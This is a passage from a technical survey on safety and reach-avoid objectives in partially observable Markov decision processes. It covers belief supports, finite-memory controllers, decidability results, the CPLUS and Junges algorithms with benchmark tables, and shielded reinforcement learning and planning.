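The winning region is still useful because it shows where safe runs are heading. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove a theorem about finite memory, but one of the paper's lemmas is false as stated. The lemma is that a run that stays safe will, with probability 1, reach a belief from which some policy guarantees safety. The four-state chain is a counterexample. Half of its runs stay safe forever, but the belief on those runs always gives some probability to state 1, so safety is never guaranteed.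 The proof uses a path to a bad state without accounting for how unlikely the agent may be to be where that path starts.

A slightly weaker statement is true and is enough for the theorem. On a run that stays safe, the belief concentrates on winning supports. Let m(b) be the largest total probability that the belief b gives to any one winning support, or 0 if no winning support exists. Then, with probability 1, either the run enters a bad state or m(b) tends to 1. In the chain, m(b) is the probability of state 2.

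The proof assumes that the agent can tell when it has entered a bad state. This assumption doesn't change the highest achievable probability of staying safe, because nothing the agent does after a violation can undo it.

The main step is to show that if m(b) is at most 1 − δ, then every policy enters a bad state within N = 2ⁿ − 1 steps with probability at least δ · p^N. Take any deterministic policy, and let s be the set of states possible under b from which this policy has no chance of entering a bad state within N steps. If s is non-empty, the agent can be certain of surviving N steps from the support s. The fixed-point algorithm finishes within N rounds, so the agent can also be certain of surviving forever from s, which means s is winning. Its probability under b is therefore at most 1 − δ. With probability at least δ, the true state lies outside s, and from there some path of at most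 N steps leads to a bad state. That path has probability at least p^N. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the bound applies to it too.

A run that keeps returning to beliefs with m(b) ≤ 1 − δ therefore faces a risk of at least δ · p^N each time. The probability of staying safe through infinitely many such risks is zero. So almost every safe run eventually keeps m(b) above 1 − δ, and since this holds for every positive δ, m(b) tends to 1.

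### Finite memory is enough for a strict threshold

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe with probability greater than α, then some finite-state controller does too. This is far from obvious if one knows only that good policies may depend on infinitely many beliefs.

Suppose that a policy stays safe with probability v > α. The controller follows this policy until the belief gives some winning support a probability of at least 1 − δ. It then acts as if the true state were in that support and plays the corresponding safe policy. The guess is wrong with probability at most δ. To keep the memory finite, the controller checks the belief every N steps and gives up after k checks. By the bound above, the original policy survives all k stretches without meeting the condition with probability at most (1 − δ · p^N)^k. The controller therefore stays safe with probability at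 least

(1 − δ) · (v − (1 − δ · p^N)^k)

This exceeds α if δ is small enough and k is then chosen large enough. For v = 0.80 and α = 0.75, δ = 0.03 and a last term smaller than 0.02 are enough, since 0.97 × 0.78 is about 0.757. The controller has to store only a finite number of histories before the switch and only the current support after it.

*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* recalls a general result on countable MDPs, which implies that an optimal policy for safety always exists and can choose its actions from the current belief alone. But this policy may have to distinguish infinitely many beliefs. The theorem shows that finite memory can come as close to the optimum as one likes, and leaves open whether it can attain it.

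### A value of 1 means certainty

The Tiger problem has value 1, but no policy succeeds with probability 1. Belly and colleagues prove that when a safety objective has value 1, some policy stays safe with probability 1.

This again follows from the bound on the number of steps. If the starting state is known and no policy is certain to be safe from it, then every policy enters a bad state within 2ⁿ − 1 steps with probability at least p^(2ⁿ − 1), so the value is at most 1 − p^(2ⁿ − 1). For a model with four states and smallest probability 0.1, the value is either 1 or at most 1 − 10⁻¹⁵.

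The gap is far too small to measure in a simulation, but theory-based tools can use it. An algorithm can determine whether the value is 1 by solving the finite game on supports, without computing the value.

### Closing in on the value

Bertrand and colleagues develop a general method for computing upper and lower bounds on values between 0 and 1 in MDPs with countably many states. Applied to safety, the method explores the process to depth n. The upper bound is the best probability of staying safe for n steps, and the lower bound is the best probability of reaching, within those steps, a state from which the agent can guarantee safety. The method increases n until the bounds are close enough.

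The bounds meet if every policy almost surely reaches either a bad state or a state from which safety can be guaranteed. Bertrand and colleagues call this property inf-decisiveness and extend it from earlier work on Markov chains. A random walk that tends to drift away from a bad state doesn't have this property. The walk may never return to the bad state, but it always has some chance of doing so, so the lower bound stays at zero.

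The belief MDP of the four-state chain has the same problem. Safety is not guaranteed at any belief the chain reaches from state 0, so the lower bound stays at 0 while the upper bound falls towards 1/2. Bertrand and colleagues therefore use a slightly modified process to prove that the safety value can be approximated to any accuracy in every POMDP.

A simple way to mend the lower bound is to let the agent bet, as in the finite-memory proof. At step n the agent names a winning support. Define

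- Uₙ as the best probability of staying safe for n steps
- Lₙ as the best probability of staying safe for n steps and then naming a winning support that contains the true state

The value can't exceed Uₙ, since a run that is safe forever is safe for n steps. It can't be below Lₙ, since an agent that has named the right support can stay safe from then on. An algorithm can compute both by checking the finitely many histories of length n. As n grows, Lₙ never falls and Uₙ never rises. The switching argument shows that Lₙ tends to the value. Uₙ does too, because with finitely many actions one can combine better and better plans for longer and longer periods into a single infinite plan that achieves the limit of Uₙ.

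In the chain, Lₙ is 1/2 from the first step on and Uₙ is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, so the bounds are less than 0.001 apart after ten steps. The general guarantee is much weaker. For a model with four states and smallest probability 0.1, the argument above ensures that Lₙ is within 0.02 of the value only after about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The value can be approximated in principle, but a working tool needs a better way to find good policies.

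### Why an exact threshold can remain out of reach

It is undecidable whether the best probability of staying safe exceeds a given α. This follows from older results on probabilistic automata. These automata are in effect POMDPs whose observations carry no information, so a policy is just a sequence of actions chosen in advance.

This undecidability is compatible with approximability. If the value is greater than α, Lₙ eventually rises above α, and if it is less, Uₙ eventually falls below α. Either crossing settles the question. But if the value equals α, neither bound ever crosses it, and undecidability means that no algorithm can resolve all such cases.

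The two ends of the scale are exceptions because both can be decided from the supports. Whether the value is greater than 0 depends on whether the agent can reach a haven, and whether it equals 1 depends on the winning region. For a threshold such as 0.95, an exact tie would rarely matter to an engineer, who has no reason to accept 0.95001 and reject 0.95. The amount of computation is a greater difficulty in practice.

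### Learning a controller and then checking it

Checking a given controller is much easier than finding a good one. A finite-state controller and a POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, and a model checker can compute its probability of safety in polynomial time. Finite memory is enough for a strict threshold, so listing all finite-state controllers and checking each in turn will eventually find a policy above the threshold if one exists. However, the number of controllers grows very quickly with the size of their memory.

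Chakraborty and colleagues propose a more directed search called CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling). It adapts L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite automaton from answers to queries about it. CPLUS uses DESPOT to answer the queries. DESPOT is a planner that samples possible futures and recommends an action for a given history. Because DESPOT maximises a discounted reward, CPLUS runs it on a version of the problem with a penalty for entering a bad state.

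CPLUS stores the recommendations in a table whose rows are histories and whose columns are possible continuations. It merges histories that have the same recommendations in every column into one memory state, which gives a candidate controller. The model checker Storm then computes the candidate's exact probability of safety. If that probability is above the threshold, CPLUS stops. If not, Storm returns a finite list of unsafe runs whose combined probability is too high, and CPLUS searches these runs for a history at which the candidate and DESPOT choose different actions. If it finds one, it adds a column that separates the wrongly merged histories and repeats the process. If it finds none, it reports failure.

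One example is a robot on a grid four cells wide and three high. It starts at the left edge in the middle row and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays in place. Leaving the grid counts as bad, and the threshold is 0.7. The first candidate controller has one memory state and always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid in four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. After one correction, CPLUS finds a controller with four memory states that moves the robot right three times and then up and down between two differently coloured cells at the right edge.

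The robot reaches that edge in three moves with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and from there it can stay safe forever. Without checking, the controller assumes that all three moves succeeded, just as the controller in the finite-memory proof assumes a winning support.

Every controller that CPLUS returns meets the threshold, because Storm has checked it. CPLUS is not guaranteed to find one in general, and no method can always find a controller or correctly report that none exists, because the problem is undecidable. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS succeeds if DESPOT's recommendations amount to a finite-memory policy that beats the threshold by some margin.

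### The grid-world experiment

The safety test used randomly generated square grids with sides of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cells, five of each size. In each grid, a random 10% of the cells are bad. The robot starts in a random safe cell, all safe cells look alike, and moves again succeed with probability 0.9. The aim is to stay out of the bad cells forever with probability above 0.2 or above 0.5.

They compared CPLUS with two existing tools. PAYNT searches through controllers of increasing size. Storm, used here as a standalone solver, explores part of the belief MDP and estimates the value of the beliefs where it stops. CPLUS and PAYNT had up to 600 seconds per problem, and Storm had 60 seconds for the exploration phase. The table gives the number of grids on which each tool found a controller above the threshold.

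| Grid | CPLUS, above 0.2 | CPLUS, above 0.5 | PAYNT, above 0.2 | PAYNT, above 0.5 | Beliefs explored by Storm | Value found by Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 17.8 million | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10.5 million | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.4 million | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.2 million | 0 |

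The other tools found controllers that stay safe with probability above 0.5 on many of the grids where Storm returned zero, so those zeros are not the true values. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that Storm's exploration does not guarantee safety from the beliefs where it stops. The four-state chain shows how a search can visit more and more beliefs without improving its lower bound. If a belief gives even a small probability to a cell from which the robot might still fall, safety from that belief isn't certain, however likely it is.

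PAYNT did at least as well as CPLUS in every row. It took at most 0.01 seconds, while CPLUS's successful runs took between 3 and 8 seconds. All of PAYNT's controllers have a single memory state. Since the safe cells look alike, such a controller has to repeat one action forever. This can only work if the edges of these grids stop the robot, so that it drives in one direction and comes to rest.

A rough calculation shows why this is good enough. If we treat the bad cells as independent, a robot that sets off in a fixed direction from a random cell reaches the wall safely with probability about 0.82 on the smallest grids, 0.65 and 0.53 on the next two sizes, and 0.44 on the largest. A controller can also choose the best of the four directions. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore easy to meet at every size, and 0.5 becomes hard to meet only on the largest grids.

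CPLUS had trouble with the higher threshold long before that. One possible cause is DESPOT's discount factor, which was 0.95 throughout. At that rate, a fall 20 steps away counts only about a third as much as an immediate one, and on a larger grid the robot has further to travel before it is safe. The paper acknowledges that problems with longer horizons may be more sensitive to the choice of discount factor.

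CPLUS has an advantage over PAYNT when a controller needs more memory. In one test, the robot has to reach a target within a limited number of steps by moving right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in 600 seconds. Storm solved the same problem in about a second. But because the test is about reaching a target in limited time, it is not evidence about staying safe forever. On the safety grids, where simple controllers were enough, trying the smallest controllers first worked best.

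## Reaching a goal without entering a bad state

An agent can often stay safe without ever reaching a target state. A reach-avoid objective rules this out by requiring the agent to visit a target state and never visit a bad one. In the almost-sure version, both must happen with probability 1. This means that no possible run may visit a bad state, though some may miss the target as long as their total probability is zero.

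### An arrival the robot cannot see

Suppose that the robot in the corridor with a sensor starts in cell 1 and has to visit cell 3. The simple safe policy, R on "edge" and L on "interior", fails because it keeps the robot in cells 1 and 2 forever. This policy works:

- At {1} and {2}, play R.
- At {2,3}, play L until "edge" appears, then start again.

The robot never plays R when it might be in cell 3 and never plays L in cell 1, so it cannot fall. Each cycle contains one attempt to move from cell 2 to cell 3, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability that the first k attempts all fail is 0.1ᵏ, so the robot visits cell 3 almost surely. The first visit takes about 2.5 moves on average.

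The visit is not sure, because the motors could fail at every attempt. In the belief-support game, the opponent can make them fail every time, whatever the policy. If arrival were sure, König's lemma would also give a fixed number of steps within which every possible run reaches the target. Researchers in AI planning make the same distinction under other names. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, explain that strong planning treats chance as an adversary, whereas almost-sure reaching is equivalent to "strong cyclic" planning, in which the agent may have to keep trying.

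The robot's observations never establish with certainty that it has arrived. After the attempt, its belief support is {2,3}, and it is in cell 3 with probability 0.9. If "edge" then appears after a single L, the robot must have been in cell 2, so the attempt failed. If "edge" first appears after n L moves, with n at least 2, the odds that the attempt succeeded are 81(n − 1) to 1, or a probability of about 98.8% for n = 2.

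This matters because the robot has to stay safe even after it reaches cell 3. If it only had to stay safe until then, it could play R forever and pass through cell 3 on its way into the pit.

### Why supports alone are not enough

To analyse this policy with supports, we must decide which supports count as having reached the target. Junges and colleagues count a support only if all its states are targets. This is too strict for the corridor. Under the policy above, the robot visits cell 3 almost surely, but its support is always {1}, {2} or {2,3}, never {3}. Counting every support that contains a target would be too generous, because such a support means only that the agent may have arrived.

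Making the target recognisable to the agent doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose state 3 of the four-state chain from the previous section is the target instead of a bad state. The belief-support MDP reaches {3} with probability 1, but the real process reaches state 3 with probability 1/2, because the support {1,2} includes state 2, which has no path to the target. The belief-support MDP correctly shows which supports the agent can reach with positive probability, but it can give the wrong answer about whether the agent reaches a target almost surely. Junges and colleagues nevertheless treat the question about the POMDP and the one about the belief-support MDP as equivalent, and Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies present solving this MDP as the existing way to decide almost-sure reachability.

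The remedy is to track pairs (q, s), where s is the support and q is the true state, which belongs to s. The agent sees only s, so its policy may depend only on s, but the analysis follows both. The corridor policy gives a Markov chain on four pairs:

| Pair | Move | With probability 0.9 | With probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, {1}) | R | (2, {2}) | (1, {1}) |
| (2, {2}) | R | (3, {2,3}) | (2, {2,3}) |
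| (3, {2,3}) | L | (2, {2,3}) | (3, {2,3}) |
| (2, {2,3}) | L | (1, {1}) | (2, {2,3}) |

The robot has arrived when the first entry is 3. Because the Markov chain is finite and every pair has a path to (3, {2,3}), the chain reaches that pair with probability 1. In the four-state chain, by contrast, the pair (2, {1,2}) leads only back to itself.

### Playing the allowed actions at random

The general argument is simplest if the agent cannot leave the target. If the agent must stay safe after reaching the target, we can add a hidden bit to each state that records whether the agent has reached it. The new target is then the set of states in which the bit is set. The corridor doesn't need this bit, because the robot can return to cell 3 from any cell.

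Call a support winning if some policy meets the reach-avoid objective almost surely from it. An action is allowed at a winning support s if every support that can follow it is also winning:

Allow(s) = {a : post_a(s) ∩ o is winning for every possible observation o}

All four safe supports in the corridor with a sensor are winning. The allowed actions are R at {1}, L at {3} and {2,3}, and both L and R at {2}.

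*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) proves that an agent wins from every winning support if it always picks uniformly at random among the allowed actions. The proof first shows that a winning policy plays only allowed actions. Any other action would lead, with positive probability, to a support from which every policy fails with positive probability, so the policy would succeed with probability below 1. Every winning support therefore has at least one allowed action, and an agent that plays only allowed actions always has a winning support. The agent is safe because no winning support contains a bad state.

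We still have to show that the agent reaches the target. For any pair (q, s) with s winning, some policy wins from s. This policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in s, including q, so under it some finite path leads from q to the target. All the actions on that path are allowed, so an agent that picks allowed actions at random follows the same path with positive probability. There are finitely many pairs, so for some N and ε > 0, the agent reaches the target within N steps with probability at least ε from every such pair. The probability of missing it for kN steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

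The random choice matters. Suppose that states x and y look alike. Action a takes the agent from x to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing, and action b does the same from y. Until the agent reaches the target, its support is {x,y}, so a deterministic rule based on the support would play the same action every time and never reach the target from one of the two states. Choosing at random works, as does alternating between a and b, though alternating takes one extra bit of memory.

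In the corridor, random play adds little delay. The robot sometimes plays L at {2} and has to start again, so it takes about 4.7 moves on average to reach cell 3 from cell 1, compared with 2.5 under the cyclic policy. In other POMDPs, even the best policy can be extremely slow. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues adapt the loops of prime length from the safety problem. In any loop state, an action a moves the agent one state further or back to the start, each with probability 1/2. The action # is fatal except in the last state of a loop, where it leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to the start. With loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, the agent must see 210 loop observations in a row before # is safe. A visit to the loops succeeds with probability 1/2²¹⁰, so the agent still reaches the target almost surely but needs more than 10⁶³ visits on average.

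In general, the shortest expected time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states, but no faster. The random policy gives this upper bound, because there are exponentially many pairs and the expected time to reach a target in a finite Markov chain is at most exponential in the chain's size.

### A fixed point inside a fixed point

To apply the definition of allowed actions, we must already know which supports are winning. In 2007, Chatterjee and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the allowed actions and the winning supports together, for games against an opponent. The algorithm needs only a small change for POMDPs, because a helpful random transition will eventually occur, whereas an opponent could keep avoiding it.

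The algorithm works with two sets of pairs. The outer set Y contains the pairs that might still be winning, and it starts with all pairs whose support contains no bad state. An action is allowed at s relative to Y if every pair that can follow it, from any state in s, belongs to Y. The inner set X contains the pairs from which the agent has a path to the target using only such actions. Define

- Spre(Y) as the pairs in Y with at least one allowed action
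- Apre(Y, X) as the pairs in Y from which some allowed action can lead to a pair in X

With Goal for the pairs whose true state is a target, the winning pairs are

νY. μX. [(Goal ∩ Spre(Y)) ∪ Apre(Y, X)]

The symbol μ stands for a least fixed point, so X starts empty and grows until nothing more qualifies. The symbol ν stands for a greatest fixed point. Each time X stops growing, it replaces Y, and the algorithm starts again with a new empty X. The algorithm ends when Y no longer changes. For each support, it has then kept either all the pairs or none of them, and the supports it has kept are the winning ones.

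In the corridor, X first receives (3, {3}) and (3, {2,3}), then (2, {2}), then (1, {1}) and finally (2, {2,3}). No pair is missing, so all four supports win. In the four-state chain with state 3 as the target, X receives (3, {3}), (1, {1,2}) and (0, {0}), but never (2, {1,2}). Once that pair is removed from Y, the only action at {0} and {1,2} is no longer allowed, so the next round removes both supports.

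A POMDP with n states has at most n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, and the algorithm takes quadratic time in the number of pairs, so it runs in exponential time. This upper bound comes from *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2008), which reduces the problem to an MDP on pairs. As printed, that MDP lets the policy see q as well as s, which gives it too much information. Suppose that two states look alike, and that in each a different action leads to a visible room next to the target, while the other action leads to a visible dead end. A policy that sees q can always choose correctly, but an agent that can't tell the states apart can't be sure of doing so. The upper bound is still correct, because the fixed point above decides the problem for an agent that doesn't see q.

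Chatterjee and colleagues proved the matching lower bound in their 2009 paper, using the POMDPs that simulate a computer. Almost-sure reachability is therefore EXPTIME-complete, as *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) also states. Chatterjee and colleagues also showed that exponential memory is necessary and sufficient, whether or not the strategy makes random choices. Almost-sure reachability is a different problem from deciding whether the value is 1, which is undecidable for reaching a target, as Belly and colleagues point out.

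Baier and colleagues also use the algorithm to decide whether an agent can visit a target infinitely often with probability 1. They add a final state and let the process move there with probability 1/2 after each visit to the target. An agent that keeps returning to the target reaches the final state with probability 1, but if it might stop returning, it might never reach the final state.

### Growing a region from simple policies

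A POMDP with a few hundred states can have far too many supports to list. Junges and colleagues therefore start from the target and gradually add supports from which they can find a simple winning policy. The result is a winning region, though not always the largest one.

They look for regions that are deadlock-free and productive. A region is deadlock-free if every support in it has an action that is certain to keep the next support in the region. It is productive if the agent can also make progress towards the target without leaving the region. In the corridor, {1} and {2} form a deadlock-free region, since the robot can play R at {1} and L at {2} forever. This region isn't productive, but adding {2,3} makes it productive.

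Junges and colleagues define progress as having a path from each support to a target support. The four-state chain satisfies this definition even though state 2 has no path to a target, so the definition should require a path from each state in each support. Their search algorithm checks individual states, which makes it more reliable than the definition.

The algorithm builds on a method by Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies that looks for a policy that uses only the latest observation. Deciding whether a winning policy of this kind exists is NP-complete, so a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, is a natural tool. The formula's true-or-false variables represent whether the policy may play a given action after a given observation, whether it can reach a given state, and whether a given state has a path of at most j steps to the target. The formula requires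 that the policy can't reach a bad state and that every state it can reach has a path of at most k steps to the target. The exact probabilities of the policy's random choices don't matter, only which actions it may play.

The corridor shows the limits of this method. When the robot observes "interior", it has to play R if it has just left cell 1, but L after its attempt to reach cell 3. No policy based only on the latest observation can do both. The user can give the policy more memory by copying the POMDP's states for each memory state, but has to choose the amount of memory and the path length k in advance.

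Junges and colleagues avoid these choices by reusing policies they have already found:

1. The region starts with the target states. A quick graph search adds states and observations from which winning is easy, and marks those from which even an agent that saw everything would risk a bad state.
2. A solver looks for a policy based on the latest observation that wins from some support not yet in the region. Every state the policy can reach must have a rank, which is a real number, and a possible successor with a lower rank. This guarantees a path to the target without fixing k.
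3. The solver keeps the actions it has found and looks for further states from which they also win.
4. The algorithm adds the new supports to the region. Since every non-empty subset of a winning support wins, it stores only the largest ones.
5. In later rounds, a policy may take a shortcut, which means switching to a stored policy either at once or after one more action. States that look alike must take the same shortcut, and the stored support must contain all of them.

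The algorithm repeats these steps until the solver finds no new support. The shortcuts add memory to the combined policy without anyone having to specify how much.

A small maze shows how this works. Three passages lead down from a corridor, with the goal at the bottom of the middle passage and traps at the bottom of the outer two. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so cells 6, 7 and 8, halfway down the passages, look alike. From the support {6,8}, the agent must go north to avoid the traps and later go south from cell 7, so no policy based only on the latest observation works. Such a policy exists from {1,5}, the cells at the two ends of the corridor. Once the region contains {1,5}, the agent can win from {6,8} by going north and taking the shortcut.

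Every support the algorithm adds is winning, but it can miss some. The largest winning region is a greatest fixed point, which the algorithm approaches from below. It may stop before reaching it if the remaining supports require a policy that shortcuts can't express. Adding memory explicitly would make the algorithm complete, but the formulas would be much larger.

### Benchmarks and limits

Junges and colleagues tested the algorithm on six kinds of grid problem, using one core of a laptop with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. In Rocks, a robot has to collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones. In Refuel, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of energy. Evade, Avoid and Intercept involve other moving agents, and in Obstacle the robot has to find an exit without stepping into a trap. The first number after each name is the side length of the grid, and the second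 is the energy capacity in Refuel and the range of vision in Evade, Avoid and Intercept.

The table gives times in seconds. "First policy" is the time the new algorithm took to find a policy that wins from the starting support, and "full run" is the time until it found no more supports. "One-shot" is the time for the earlier method, using the best memory and path length the researchers could find by hand. The last column gives the time for a standard model checker applied to the belief-support MDP.

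| Problem | States | Supports | First policy | Full run | One-shot | Belief-support MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 17 | 19 | 120 | 400 |
| Rocks 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 | 753 | time-out | time-out |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 219 |
| Refuel 7, 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 3 | under 1 | out of memory |
| Evade 6, 2 | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 49 | 142 | 12 | time-out |
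| Evade 7, 2 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 | 613 | 270 | time-out |
| Avoid 6, 3 | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 10 | 167 | 22 | time-out |
| Avoid 7, 4 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 | 745 | 53 | time-out |
| Intercept 7, 1 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 11 | 116 | 8 | time-out |
| Intercept 7, 2 | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2 | 86 | 1 | time-out |
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | under 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 | 30 | 195 | out of memory |

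The new algorithm finished on all twelve problems, while the belief-support MDP was small enough to solve on only three. The one-shot method was sometimes faster, but the times in the table exclude the search for its settings. With two memory states and paths of up to 30 steps on every problem, the one-shot method ran out of time on six problems and found no policy on two others.

The number of supports is a poor guide to the running time. Refuel 7, 7 has nearly a trillion times as many supports as Evade 6, 2, yet its full run took 3 seconds, while Evade's took 142. Evade is slow because each formula describes thousands of states. Rocks 6 has only 816 states, but it needed 284 rounds and 13,650 solver calls.

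Runs on Rocks 6; Evade 7, 2; and Avoid 7, 4 each took more than two-thirds of the time limit. Enlarging the Evade grid from 6 × 6 to 7 × 7 made the full run about four times as long, so at that rate an 8 × 8 grid would exceed the limit. If an agent needs only one policy, the run can sometimes stop much earlier (after 40 seconds instead of 745 in Avoid 7, 4), but the agent then has a far smaller region to move in.

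Junges and colleagues report that their regions matched the largest possible ones on these benchmarks, but their table supports this for only the three problems where the belief-support MDP gave a result for comparison. It is unknown how often the algorithm misses winning supports on the larger problems.

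## Restricting a learning or planning agent to safe actions

Many policies may stay inside a winning region, and some earn far more reward than others. A shield is a filter that removes every action that could take the belief support out of the region and lets the agent choose among the rest. Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Without a shield, the agent has to try a fatal action before it can learn to avoid it.

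### From a winning region to a shield

At each step, a shielded agent does the following:

1. It updates its support using its last action and observation.
2. For each available action, it works out every support that could come next and checks whether the region contains all of them.
3. It discards the actions that fail this check.
4. It chooses among the remaining actions by its own learned or planned values.

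In the corridor with a sensor, the shield allows both actions only at {2}. With this same shield, a robot rewarded in cell 3 can learn to play R at {2}, and one rewarded in cell 1 can learn to play L there.

If the objective is safety alone, every policy that obeys the shield is safe with certainty, even one from a half-trained neural network. Reaching a target requires more, because an agent could stay in the region forever without making progress. Junges and colleagues therefore also require the agent to be fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often at any support that keeps recurring. An agent that explores at random is fair, but one that has settled on a fixed policy may not be.

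If the region is the largest possible, the shield blocks an action only when no policy could still guarantee the objective after it, so no other shield with the same guarantee can allow more actions. With a smaller region, such as one from a search that stops early, the shield may also block safe actions.

### What the model must contain

To build a shield, an engineer must know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, state the conditions on transitions. For a reach-avoid objective, the model must contain exactly the transitions of the real process. For safety, it may contain extra ones, but it must not omit any. (One sentence in the paper reverses this last condition, but the formal definition is right.)

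Omitting a single possible transition from the model can break the safety guarantee. Suppose the corridor model leaves out the possibility that L fails in cell 3. If the robot starts in cell 3, plays L and sees "interior", it computes the support {2} instead of {2,3}, and the shield allows R. But the robot may still be in cell 3, so R carries a 9% risk of a fall. The robot gets no warning, because every observation before the fall is consistent with the faulty model. If it keeps choosing at random among the allowed actions, it eventually falls with probability 1.

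An extra transition in the model can only make the computed support larger, so a safety shield becomes more cautious but remains correct. A reach-avoid shield can fail if progress depends on the extra transition. For example, if the model includes a move into cell 3 that a locked door actually blocks, a robot that depends on that move stays safe but never reaches its goal.

The list of possible transitions is hard to learn from data because a transition that has not appeared may just be rare. A transition with probability p fails to appear in n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials, this is about 0.00004 for p = 0.01, but 0.999 for a one-in-a-million transition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with fully observed processes, therefore assumes a minimum transition probability when the list is unknown. Its shields must work for every model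 consistent with the samples, and with too few samples no shield meets the required safety level.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also guards against the worst case among learned models. If no action in a state meets its safety threshold, it allows those that come closest, so the agent can still act there but without meeting the threshold.

### Shielded reinforcement learning

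Carr and colleagues tested shields on the six kinds of grid problem from the previous section, using winning regions computed with the algorithm of Junges and colleagues. They trained agents with five deep reinforcement learning methods, with and without a shield. For agents trained with one of these methods, REINFORCE, for 5,000 episodes, the table shows the number of episodes that violated the safety requirement, averaged over the six problems.

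| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the requirement in 63% of training episodes. When the shield was suddenly removed partway through training, the agent violated the requirement in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes, so it had learned little about avoiding danger while the shield was blocking unsafe actions. Carr and colleagues phased the shield out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agent could then occasionally take an unsafe action and learn from the penalty while the shield still blocked most such actions.

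Shielded agents also learned faster, because their episodes didn't end in early crashes. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner and received an average reward of −100, when 991 was possible.

In one test on Obstacle, an unshielded agent did much worse than a shielded agent, even though it had more information. The unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of allowed actions as inputs, while the shielded agent received only the observation.

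The shield made little difference in Evade, where it mainly blocked actions with a very low risk of collision. In Refuel, it reduced performance when episodes were short. Unshielded agents often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, whereas the shield made agents turn back to recharge. This disadvantage faded as episodes got longer.

### Shielded planning

A shield can also restrict an agent that plans rather than learns. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP) simulates thousands of possible futures before each move and picks the action with the best estimated return. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles.

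In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to POMCP in two places. "Prior pruning" removes unsafe actions only from the agent's next move, while "on-the-fly backtracking" also removes them inside the simulated futures. They ran 40,000 simulations per move on nine versions of Obstacle, Refuel and Rocks, and averaged the results over ten runs. Reaching the goal earned 1,000 points. The table covers seven of the nine problems and uses shields computed in parts, which were available for all of them.

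| Problem | States | Return without shield | Unsafe visits without shield | Return with pruning | Return with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 9 | 82 | 974 | 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 272 | 861 | 20.4 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel 9, 6 | 470 | 742 | 40.0 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel 12, 8 | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks 6, 3 | 4,157 | 1,001 | 0.7 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks 8, 4 | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
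| Rocks 9, 6 | 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run visited an unsafe state. Backtracking usually earned more reward than pruning because its simulations obey the same restrictions as the agent. With pruning, the planner can steer the agent toward an unsafe shortcut that looks good in simulation, and the shield then blocks the shortcut when the agent reaches it.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than an exact shield's, because the particles can miss a possible state. A sample of 10,000 independent particles omits a state with belief probability 0.0001 about 37% of the time, and a state with probability one in a million about 99% of the time. The planner could avoid this by tracking the exact support for the shield and using particles only to estimate returns. This would require no further knowledge, since computing the winning region already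 requires the list of possible transitions.

### Dividing a shield into parts

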